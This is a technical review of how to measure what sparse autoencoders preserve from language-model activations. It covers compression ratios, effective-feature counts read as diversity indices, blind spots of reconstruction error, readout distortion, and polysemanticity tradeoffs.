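Guo and colleagues use the number of active features as a proxy for memory, which leaves out the bits needed to record which features are active. In a comparison at 64 bits, they count two 32-bit values as 64 bits. Each value also needs a 14-bit address, since there are 16,384 features, so the total is 92 bits. The omission matters far more for their binary version, which has 64 active features at one bit each. Identifying those features takes at least 600 bits, or 896 if each has its own 14-bit address. The dense binary embedding in the same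 comparison fits in 64 bits because its positions are fixed. The sparse binary version's higher classification score, 74.1 against 64.5, therefore requires at least ten times the storage.

### One concept is at most one bit

All of these ratios describe the whole activation or embedding, and a yes-or-no concept accounts for at most one bit of it. In Bloom's SAE that is one bit out of 1,100 to 1,400, too little for the total to show whether the concept survived. Deleting one active feature shortens the code by about 22 bits, or 1.5%. The deletion removes all the information about the concept if no other feature carried it, and none if the feature was unrelated, but the compression ratio is almost the same either way.

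A code can also keep most of the information relevant to one concept and almost nothing else. In the GPT-2 failure experiment, recording whether feature 17,491, the keys feature, is on takes about 0.61 bits per prompt, compared with 5,376 bits for the dense activation. The compression ratio is nearly 9,000, yet this on-off signal keeps most of the dense probe's ability to predict failure.

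## Compression ratio as effective features per neuron

The ratios above treat the activation as the original and the sparse code as its compressed version. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the features as the original and the network as the compressor, because a network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. Its compression ratio is the number of features in effective use divided by the number of neurons. The SAE is used only to estimate the features.

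### Counting effective features

The count starts from each feature's share of the total activation. The experimenter runs the network on many samples, encodes each activation with an SAE, and adds up each feature's values over all samples. With $z_{i,s}$ for the value of feature $i$ on sample $s$,

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \sum_s z_{j,s}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}$$

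Bereska and colleagues call $F$ the number of effective features and $F/N$ the compression ratio, where $N$ is the number of neurons (the dimension $d$ of the activation). If all features have equal shares, $F$ is simply their number. It falls as the shares become less equal, and a feature that never fires adds nothing. Here are two cases with five features and two neurons:

| Shares of total activation | $H(p)$ | $F$ | $F/N$ |
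|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 1.61 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

By the paper's definition, a layer is in superposition when the ratio exceeds 1, so both cases qualify.

The effective-feature ratio $F/N$ can change while the coordinate ratio $d/L_0$ stays fixed. For example, if an SAE on GPT-2 small always has 65 active features of equal strength, $d/L_0$ is 11.8. $F/N$ is 0.08 if the same 65 features fire on every token ($F = 65$), but 32 if all 24,576 features fire equally often ($F = 24{,}576$).

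### Validation

The main test uses toy models, where the researcher knows the true features. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of them to compress 20 features into 5 neurons, varying how often the features were absent, from 0.1% to 99.9% of the time. They computed reference values for superposition from each model's weights, then trained an SAE with 40 features on its activations and calculated $F/N$ from the SAE alone. The correlation between $F/N$ and the reference values was 0.94. An older measure, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons, worked on the toy models' own weights but not on the SAE's, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of 1 to 4.

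A correlation of 0.94 supports using the measure to rank networks. It gives weaker support for treating $F$ as a count, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were double the true value. The wide range of sparsity also makes a high correlation easier to get.

A second test checked whether $F$ keeps growing as the dictionary gets larger. A network with 64 hidden neurons learned three parity tasks, each requiring it to tell whether four bits contained an odd number of ones. Dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, $F$ levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it was still rising at the largest size, which the researchers attribute to the SAE splitting single features into spurious finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The count therefore depends on the SAE's settings, and the paper recommends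 comparing networks only under identical settings.

### What the measure finds in trained networks

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered $F$ by up to half on the parity tasks. This was unexpected because earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons respond to more features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then occupies several neurons as a safeguard, which leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

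Two small algorithmic tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one, gave a different result. The researchers took transformers compiled directly from readable programs, so their workings are known, and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions ($N$) and about 12 effective features ($F$), a ratio of roughly 0.3. The ratio rose to 1 as the dimensions shrank, but went no higher. With further compression, $F$ fell along with $N$, and the network eventually stopped working. This is the best evidence in the paper that $F$ can correspond to a required number of neurons. The researchers explain that these tasks use most features on most inputs, so the features cannot share neurons.

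$F$ also dropped sharply when a network learning addition modulo 53 grokked, meaning that it suddenly began to generalise after memorising its training examples. Across checkpoints, $F$ had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity from statistical learning theory. This correlation comes from a single training run in which both quantities declined, and a shared trend alone can produce a high one.

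The only language model in the study is Pythia-70M, with 512 neurons per layer and published SAEs of 32,768 features. Feed-forward (MLP) blocks had the most effective features and attention blocks the fewest. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again before a final decline. For the block with the most features, one passage reports 21,000 features that fire at all and 5,600 effective features, or 11 per neuron, but a figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron. The order of the layers may be reliable, but the ratio is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

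### Adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues used $F$ to test the theory that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give wrong answers. If the theory is right, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. They tested image classification networks of several sizes and found that $F$ rose to as much as twice its starting value in tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Small networks generally lost features and large ones gained them. Within a single ResNet-18, a standard image network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many.

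The researchers conclude that networks add defensive features if they have spare capacity and discard features if they don't. As exceptions, they report that mild adversarial training sometimes raised $F$ where stronger training lowered it, and that some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found only reductions in toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons. The study used the sum of squared weights instead of entropy and covered only sparsity levels at which adversarial training was known to remove more features. In one experiment, Elimadi made 70 of the features weak and 30 strong, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The design nearly guarantees this result, because weak features never exceed 0.2 and the attack could shift the input by about 1, enough to erase or fake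 any of them.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they measure different quantities and 100 features competing for 20 neurons leave little spare capacity. Shi and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Gorton and Lewis in which SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust ResNet-18 networks with less error at the same sparsity, but they note that reconstruction error is only an indirect sign of how many features a network has. They consider the link between shared directions and vulnerability established in controlled examples but unresolved for deep networks in general.

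### Is $F$ a minimum number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues give $F$ a stronger interpretation than "features in use": they call it the minimum number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, and justify this with Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem gives the average number of bits per symbol that a lossless code needs for a source that emits one symbol at a time with probabilities $p$. This number is the entropy, and its exponential is the number of equally likely symbols that would be just as unpredictable.

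Neither quantity is a number of neurons. For example, the theorem gives 2.32 bits for identifying one of five equally likely symbols, but a single neuron with five distinguishable levels could encode which symbol it is.

Features also differ from symbols because several can fire at once. Whether features can share neurons depends largely on which ones fire together, but the shares $p$ pool activity over all samples and so lose this information. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two independent on-off features are at opposite ends of one neuron. If each is on with probability $q$, a ReLU readout explains a fraction $1 - q/(1-q)$ of each feature's variance.

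| How often each feature is on | $F/N$ | Variance explained by the readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 99% |
| 25% | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |

The ratio is 2 in every row, although the loss ranges from negligible to complete.

$F$ can overestimate or underestimate the minimum number of neurons needed. Three equally used features that never fire together can be recovered exactly from two neurons, yet $F$ is 3. With unlimited precision, two neurons could hold any number of features that fire one at a time, since the angle of the activation would identify the feature and its length would give the strength. $F$ is too low for the five features with one share of 0.6 and four of 0.1 if all five vary independently on every input. Recovering them exactly then takes five neurons, but $F$ is only 3.4. Giving each feature its own perpendicular direction also takes five neurons, however unequal the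 shares are.

The formula for $F$ contains neither the number of features active at once nor the decoder, but in theoretical results the required width depends on both. Suppose at most $k$ of $D$ features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout able to recover every such combination needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. For a decoder that searches for a sparse solution, a width proportional to $k \log(D/k)$ is enough if the feature directions are suitable. Doubling $k$ thus roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear readout, but only roughly doubles it for the sparse decoder.

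### What the paper's appendix says

The appendix to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* more modestly describes $F$ as a measure of "effective representational diversity" that only approximates the number of distinct features the network computes with. The approximation assumes that SAE features match the network's own features one to one, that features combine by addition, that larger values mean greater importance, and that features contribute independently. The paper acknowledges that real networks violate such assumptions.

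The appendix's argument for using activation size also contains an error. It derives a feature's value as its contribution to the reconstruction divided by the penalty $\lambda$, which would leave the shares unchanged because every value is divided by the same number. But in the earlier shrinkage calculation, the penalty subtracts a fixed $\lambda/2$ from a feature that fires alone, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their value.

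The penalty affects $F$. Suppose two features fire equally often, never together, with true strengths of 1 and 0.3. With no penalty, their shares are 0.77 and 0.23, and $F$ is 1.72. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE's values are 0.8 and 0.1, the shares are 0.89 and 0.11, and $F$ drops to 1.42, even though the network is the same.

### Effective features as a diversity index

Ecologists have long used the same formula to count species. Jost's *Entropy and diversity* explains that entropy measures uncertainty about the species of one randomly sampled individual, while its exponential gives an effective number of species. A community with an effective number of 3.4 is as diverse, by this index, as one with 3.4 equally common species. Read this way, $F$ describes how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the SAE's features and doesn't imply anything about neurons.

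The effective number is one of a family of indices that give different weights to rare species. For five species, one with a share of 0.6 and four with shares of 0.1, the index that ignores abundance is 5, the entropy index is 3.4, and the index based on squared shares is 2.5. All three are legitimate measures of diversity, and Jost prefers the entropy version because it weights each species exactly by its frequency. If any of them were a minimum number of neurons, there would have to be a reason to prefer it based on how the network works.

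Ecology also helps explain the problem of split features. If ecologists divide every species into two equal groups and count each group as a species, the effective number of species doubles, whatever the original shares were. Similarly, if a wider SAE replaces every feature with two that share its activity equally, $F$ doubles although the network has not changed.

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that the usual index treats distinct species as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle count as much as six very different animals. Their alternative uses a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between each pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical:

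$$F_Z = \prod_i \Big(\sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j\Big)^{-p_i}$$

If an SAE splits each of five equally used features into two identical ones, $F$ is 10 but $F_Z$ is still 5. Computing $F_Z$ for an SAE requires a suitable measure of similarity between features. The absolute cosine between decoder directions would not work, because the many small overlaps add up and $F_Z$ could never exceed the number of neurons. Measuring how often two features fire on the same texts might work better, though it could also merge different features that tend to occur together.

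Bereska and colleagues tried to correct for features that fire together by using the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, but abandoned this, reasoning that the matrix can have no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are neurons. This limit holds for linear functions of the activation, but not for a ReLU code. For example, if one neuron takes the values 1, 0 and −1, two ReLU features can take the corresponding values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and their covariance matrix generally has two nonzero eigenvalues. The approach may therefore be worth revisiting.

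### From a whole layer to one concept

The calculation of $F$ uses no concept labels, so $F/N$ cannot measure how much information a layer carries about any particular concept. As with the bit ratio, deleting the only feature that carries a concept barely changes $F/N$. With 5,000 equally used features in 768 neurons, $F/N$ rounds to 6.51 both before and after the deletion.

A researcher could restrict the count to features associated with the concept, rescale their shares to add up to 1, and calculate $F$ again. The result would measure how evenly activation is spread across these features, but not how well they predict the concept, because a feature can have large values without being informative. In the GPT-2 failure experiment, features 17,491 and 7,536 have almost identical effect sizes, but their shares of activation on the failed prompts are 93% and 7%, so they count as only 1.3 effective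 features. Weighting features by effect size instead would give a count of 2, but near-duplicate features would still inflate it. Dividing either count by $N$ would add little, since the same neurons also carry all the other features.

Comparing texts with and without the concept gets closer to the question. Jost describes how to divide the diversity of a pooled set of communities by the average diversity within them. Treating the two classes of text as equally weighted communities gives

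$$\frac{e^{H(\bar p)}}{e^{(H(p^{+}) + H(p^{-}))/2}}$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the shares within each class and $\bar p$ is their average. The ratio is 1 if both classes use the features in the same proportions and 2 if they have no features in common. Its logarithm is the information about the concept in one randomly chosen unit of activation.

Even this can greatly understate the information in the code. Suppose that in texts with the concept, the first feature has a 0.6 share of the activation and four others have 0.1 each, while texts without the concept never use the first feature and divide their activation equally among the other four. The ratio is 1.32, or 0.40 bits. But if the first feature fires on every text with the concept, checking whether it is on identifies the concept perfectly, which is 1 bit. The diversity ratio gives a lower figure because it considers one unit of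 activation at a time, whereas a probe can use the whole code for each text.

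## What reconstruction error leaves out

A sparse code can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still lose a concept. Squared error weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it, and a concept can lie along a direction with very little variance.

### How a good reconstruction can lose a concept

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and only one direction carries a certain balanced concept. Values along it average 1 on texts with the concept and −1 on texts without it, with a normal spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 within each class. The variance along this direction is 1.25, or 0.125% of the total. Two codes could then compare like this:

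| What the code loses | Variance explained | AUC of a linear probe on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction and nothing else | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 7.4% of the variance, all in other directions | 92.6% | 0.998 |

The second code has 59 times the error of the first, but only the second keeps the concept. Training on squared error favors the first code, because reconstructing an unrelated direction with a variance of 12.5 reduces the error ten times as much as reconstructing the concept's direction.

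Bloom's GPT-2 SAE loses 7.4% of the variance at layer 8. With 768 dimensions, an average direction holds 0.13% of the variance, so a 7.4% loss could remove 57 average directions completely, or many more low-variance ones. The SAE's full code still predicted GPT-2's failures as well as the dense activation did, but nobody could have known this from the variance explained.

Reconstruction error also gives little weight to rare properties. An on-off property with strength $a$ and probability $p$ contributes $a^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance, so a property present half the time contributes 25 times as much as an equally strong one present 1% of the time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, whose frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%. Four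 types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE found only 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Even when every direction was equally frequent, a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance, although TopK found almost all of them.

In many language models, a single direction holds most of the variance, because a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Let $w_1$ be its share, and let $U$ be the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Then

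$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\, U_{\text{top}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the top direction almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{top}}$ is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained. On GPT-2 small, where the top direction held 97% of the variance, their SAEs explained 99.6% of the total but left about 14% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

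The ratio of $U_{\text{rest}}$ to $U_{\text{total}}$ depends heavily on preprocessing. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it was 10.9 on the original activations but 1.03 after the normalisation those SAEs use. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the median ratio was 2.1.

Even the error outside the top direction does not show which concepts survive. When Delisle and Tan removed the top direction before training and added it back afterwards, the remaining error fell by up to 34%, but results from probes on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average over four tasks for every model. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), rescaling all directions to equal variance before training raised sparse-probing accuracy by about 7% while making reconstruction slightly worse. This fits the idea that low-variance directions hold useful information, though whitening also gives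 more weight to directions that contain only noise.

### Readout distortion

A more direct approach is to compare what probes predict from the activations with what they predict from the reconstructions. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, does this with ridge regression, which fits a linear probe by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ activations, and let $y$ be the list of their labels. The fitted probe's predictions are $K_X y$, where

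$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$$

and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. $K_X$ is called the ridge prediction operator. It does not depend on the labels, so the same matrix gives the probe's predictions for every possible concept. For a concept with labels $y$, the readout distortion is

$$\lVert K_X\, y - K_{\hat X}\, y \rVert^2$$

where $\hat X$ holds the reconstructions. Each side has its own probe, fitted from scratch. Replacing $y$ with all $n$ perpendicular labellings of unit length and adding the results gives $\lVert K_X - K_{\hat X} \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

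Deshpande proves that two reconstructions with equal error and equal sparsity can preserve different readouts. The proof uses two tokens in two dimensions, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and sets $n\lambda = 1$. For a label that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, the probe predicts $1^2/(1^2 + 1) = 0.5$ on the first token, because the penalty shrinks its weights. If the reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0), the refitted probe predicts $1.5^2/(1.5^2 + 1) = 0.692$. The distortion is $0.192^2$, or 0.037.

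| Reconstructions | Squared error | Active features per token | Distortion, label on token 1 | Distortion, label on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.037 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.037 |

The two codes have the same error, sparsity and total distortion, but each preserves a readout that the other changes. The same construction works for any positive penalty.

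Readout distortion measures any change in the predictions, whether for better or worse. In the example, the reconstruction moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.692, which is closer to the correct label, so the distortion comes from making the concept easier to read. If the first activation had shrunk to (0.5, 0) instead, the squared error would still be 0.25, but the prediction would fall to 0.2 and the distortion would be 0.09. Readout distortion also uses predictions on the same examples used to fit the probe, so it does not replace a held-out AUC.

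### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

Deshpande adds readout distortion to the training loss, next to squared error. To see what this changes, consider a simpler problem in which the reconstruction may use only a limited number of directions. If $\sigma^2$ is the sum of squared activation values along a direction, leaving that direction out adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error but only $(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + n\lambda))^2$ to the total readout distortion. With $n\lambda = 1$, the costs are:

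| $\sigma^2$ | Added squared error | Added readout distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

Squared error weights the strongest direction 100 times as heavily as the weakest, while readout distortion weights it about four times as heavily. Both measures rank the directions in the same order, so in this simplified problem minimizing either one sacrifices the weakest directions first. Preserving a weak direction requires giving extra weight to the labels that depend on it. Deshpande tried this on artificial data with a chosen family of weak features, and the median distortion for that family fell by 25% with no increase in reconstruction error. The method requires the researcher to know in advance which concepts to protect.

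The language-model experiments weighted all labellings equally. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations after block 8, with 16,384 features and a budget of 32 active ones. Within each pair, only the loss differed. On held-out tokens, the decoder-preserving SAEs had 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% less readout distortion than the standard ones, and their reconstruction error was also lower, by 0.06% to 0.31%. Making the weight on the new loss term eight times larger cut distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by 7%.

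The improvement was an average over labellings. The decoder-preserving SAE was clearly better on 67% to 69% of thousands of random labellings and clearly worse on 9% to 10%, while the rest showed no clear difference. These labellings assign arbitrary numbers to groups of 128 tokens, so they are not concepts that anyone would look for.

### Refitted probes, the frozen model and single features

Lower readout distortion did not improve predictions on every task. Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and compared its next-token predictions with the original ones. On ordinary web text, the decoder-preserving SAEs disturbed the predictions 1.0% to 2.6% less than the standard SAEs did. They did worse on indirect object identification, the task from the GPT-2 failure experiment in which the model has to name the recipient. The original model was right on 99.7% of 2,048 prompts, and accuracy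 was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the decoder-preserving SAEs than with the standard ones.

The decoder-preserving SAE also did not make concepts easier to find in a few features. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, Deshpande ran five-feature probes on 113 labelled tasks, grouped into 60 families of related concepts. The decoder-preserving SAE's AUC was 0.0039 lower on average (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0069). Probes on the full code showed almost no difference. Because this was only one pair, the small disadvantage may not hold for other training runs.

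These tests measure separate properties. Suppose a faulty decoder rotated every reconstruction by the same angle. A refitted probe would make exactly the same predictions as before, so readout distortion would be zero. But GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights, so the rotation would make the model's output worse. This is why Deshpande keeps squared error in the loss. A reconstruction can also leave the output unchanged but lose a concept that the later layers don't use. And a code could preserve both the probes' predictions and the output while spreading each concept over a hundred features.

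Measuring retention with a new probe on the code or the reconstruction therefore doesn't establish anything definite about the frozen model. The increase in GPT-2's prediction loss with Bloom's SAE does measure an effect on the frozen model, but it is an average over all predictions, so it can't show whether a particular concept survived.

### The price of clean features

A concept that needs only one feature may still not have that feature to itself. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* examines why an SAE might mix concepts, using a model in which each activation is a sum of known concept directions $v_\ell$. An SAE with $m$ features, whose directions are $u_i$, has a polysemanticity of

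$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(u_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A feature that points along a single concept contributes 0 to the sum. One halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it contributes 0.5. The tradeoff is then a function

$$R^{*}(D_0, P_0) = \min\{R : D \le D_0,\; P \le P_0\}$$

which gives the lowest rate $R$ that an SAE can reach if its distortion $D$ and polysemanticity $P$ stay within set limits. As before, the paper measures rate in active features and distortion as squared error.

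The paper's first result is that $R^{*}$ never falls when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter. A stricter limit rules out some SAEs and admits no new ones, so the best remaining rate can only stay the same or rise. The same holds for the lowest distortion at a given rate. This argument needs no assumptions about the data, but it does not prove that a stricter limit ever increases rate or distortion. The abstract describes the increase as necessary, but the main text states that it can be zero for some data.

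To put a number on the cost, the paper assumes that all concepts have a strength of 1 and perpendicular directions. If each feature represents one concept, every concept present in a text either uses one active feature or adds one unit of squared error. Rate and distortion therefore add up to the average number of concepts present:

$$R + D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert_0$$

where $c$ lists which concepts are present. Mixed features can do better than this. Suppose two concepts are both present in half of all texts and both absent from the rest, so that the average number present is 1.

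| Features | Rate | Distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each concept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One, for the first concept only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One, for both concepts together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The paper uses the term "rate tax" for the extra active features that clean codes need. Its theorem states that a clean SAE at least as accurate as the best mixed one must have a rate of at least $\mathbb{E}\lVert c \rVert_0 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest distortion of any clean SAE that meets this accuracy condition. In the table $\delta$ is 0, so the clean rate is at least 1, which is twice the mixed rate. The theorem assumes that no clean SAE matches the best mixed one within the same budget, so it gives the size of the tax without proving that the tax exists.

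A shortage of features has a similar effect. Suppose there are three concepts but only two features, and a clean SAE represents the second and third concepts. Replacing the second concept's feature with one for "first and second together" lowers the error if

$$\Pr(\text{first and second}) > \Pr(\text{second without first})$$

Merging reduces reconstruction error when the second concept appears with the first more often than without it. This can happen even if the two are uncorrelated. If they are independent and each is present 60% of the time, merging reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.48. The paper concludes that the benefit of merging depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. This distinction matters less for rare concepts, because a rare concept that accompanies another more than half the time must be correlated with it.

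These calculations rely on the strong assumptions that concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, that the SAE has no biases, and that its features are simple sums of concepts. Perpendicular directions also rule out superposition, which is the main reason for using SAEs. But the paper also reports a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and stricter limits on polysemanticity again came with a higher rate or distortion.

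This matters for $k$-sparse probes because a merged feature can look like a clean one. Suppose a feature fires only when concepts A and B are both present, and 90% of the test texts with A also contain B. A one-feature probe for A then has an AUC of 0.95, although the SAE has no feature for A alone. If only 20% of the texts with A contained B, the same feature would score 0.60. A low feature count is therefore better evidence of a clean feature if the test includes enough texts in which the concept appears without the concepts that usually occur with it.

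### Testing the interpretability metrics

The true concept directions in a language model are unknown, so nobody can calculate $P$ directly. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* instead checks whether existing metrics behave as $P$ should. If one SAE has a lower rate and lower distortion than another, the theory suggests it should be at least as polysemantic. The paper applied this rule to nine metrics from SAEBench, using published scores for Gemma SAEs, and counted how often each metric ranked a pair of SAEs incorrectly. The error rate would be zero for a perfect metric and 50% for a random one.

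Sparse probing had the best result on TopK SAEs, with 35% of pairs in the wrong order, but it had 71% in the wrong order on ReLU SAEs. Automated interpretability scores, which use a language model to judge explanations of features, had 89% in the wrong order on TopK SAEs and 99% on ReLU SAEs. Only the feature-splitting metric was below 50% for both types, with 44% on TopK and 41% on ReLU.

These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within each budget, but the test compares individual trained SAEs, which may be far from the best possible. Also, among SAEs of the same type and width, lower distortion usually comes with a higher rate, so one rarely beats another on both. Many of the pairs therefore probably differ in width or training length, either of which could affect a metric for other reasons.

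### Loss from the dictionary and loss from the encoder

When an SAE's code loses a concept, the dictionary may have no suitable direction for it, or the encoder may fail to activate the right features even though the directions are good.

An SAE's encoder computes every feature's value in one pass, independently of the other features' values. Suppose two features have unit directions with an inner product of 0.6, and an activation contains only the first, with strength 1. If the encoder projects the activation onto each direction, it gives 1 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second. A threshold that removes the false value also removes the second feature whenever it is present with a strength below 0.6. Different encoder weights could prevent this for two features, but not for thousands of features that share 768 dimensions.

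Classical sparse coding avoids the problem by searching for the best code for each activation separately:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\, z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

An algorithm such as FISTA finds the best sparse code for an activation in a hundred or more small steps. If the first feature fully accounts for the activation, the second feature's value falls to zero because it has nothing left to explain. The amortisation gap is how far a one-pass encoder falls short of the best sparse code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a simple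 nonlinearity, always has a gap when it must recover sparse features from fewer dimensions than there are features.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations with known features to separate the loss caused by an SAE's dictionary from the loss caused by its encoder. They kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, and also ran FISTA with the true dictionary. They then matched each method's features one to one with the true features and scored the method by the average correlation between the matched pairs.

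| Dictionary | Method of finding the code | Typical correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's | One-pass encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE's | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |

Better inference barely helped when the dictionary was wrong, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary was the main problem. With only 100 true features, however, a TopK SAE learned good directions and reached a correlation of about 0.87. With 5,000 or more, even the alternating method failed to learn a good dictionary.

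Some of the shortfall also came from the encoder. With 5,000 features and a better choice of $\lambda$, FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with roughly 0.95 for the true dictionary. On those figures, the encoder accounts for 0.15 of the shortfall and the dictionary for 0.55.

A more powerful encoder may also misrepresent concepts when they occur in new combinations. In a small example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial activations that never combined the first and third. Adding a layer to the encoder made its codes nearly perfect on the combinations in the training data, but the encoder represented the new combination using only those combinations.

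Their experiments also suggest how many dimensions any method needs to recover the code. FISTA with the true dictionary began to succeed at about $2k\ln(D/k)$ dimensions, for $k$ active features out of $D$. The test by Korznikov and colleagues had 20 active features out of 3,200, for which the formula gives 203 dimensions. The activations had only 100, so recovering the code was unusually hard for their SAEs. For Bloom's SAE, with 65 active features out of 24,576, the formula gives 772 dimensions, almost exactly GPT-2's 768. The formula assumes random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that GPT-2's codes are near the limit of what even an ideal encoder could recover.

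The balance between the two kinds of loss may be different in real models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied dictionaries whose directions have few nonzero entries, which saves storage. With the dictionary fixed, replacing the encoder with an iterative method improved a score for how well the language model works with the reconstructions, by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This recovered most of the gap to larger dictionaries. These results are compatible with the artificial tests, since a better search can improve reconstruction even if the directions do not match the model's own features. The gap was largest for the most restricted dictionaries, so it may be smaller for ordinary SAEs.

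On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared full-code probes on eight text-classification tasks. Accuracy averaged 94.6% for a TopK SAE, 95.6% for the dense activation and 95.8% for the alternating method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also replaced the standard SAE procedure on this model, and single-feature accuracy rose from 0.774 to 0.789. Both studies changed the dictionary and the inference method together, so neither shows which change raised accuracy.

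A researcher could separate the loss caused by the SAE's encoder from the other losses for a given concept by training three probes: one on the dense activation, one on the SAE's code, and one on codes that FISTA finds using the same dictionary. If their AUCs were 0.95, 0.85 and 0.92, better inference would recover 0.07 of the 0.10 lost, and the remaining 0.03 would come from the dictionary or the limit on active features. FISTA's $\lambda$ should be set so that both codes have the same average number of active features. Otherwise, the comparison would also reflect a difference in sparsity.

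## Choosing a dense baseline for a sparse code

A trained linear probe reduces an activation to a single number, $w \cdot x + b$. On GPT-2 small, the activation has 768 coordinates, so the probe's coordinate ratio is 768, and its retention is 100% by definition. A single SAE feature that detects a concept has the same ratio but usually a lower score. A large reduction in coordinates is therefore not an achievement in itself. Anyone comparing a sparse code with a dense one has to specify which dense alternative they use and what the two have in common.

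### What a sparse autoencoder adds to a probe

A dense probe learns its direction from labels for one concept, so each new concept requires new labels and a new direction. SAE training fixes 24,576 directions before anyone chooses a concept. A probe on one SAE feature then uses labels only to select the feature, which takes 14.6 bits, and to fit a weight and an offset, whereas a dense probe has to fit 769 numbers.

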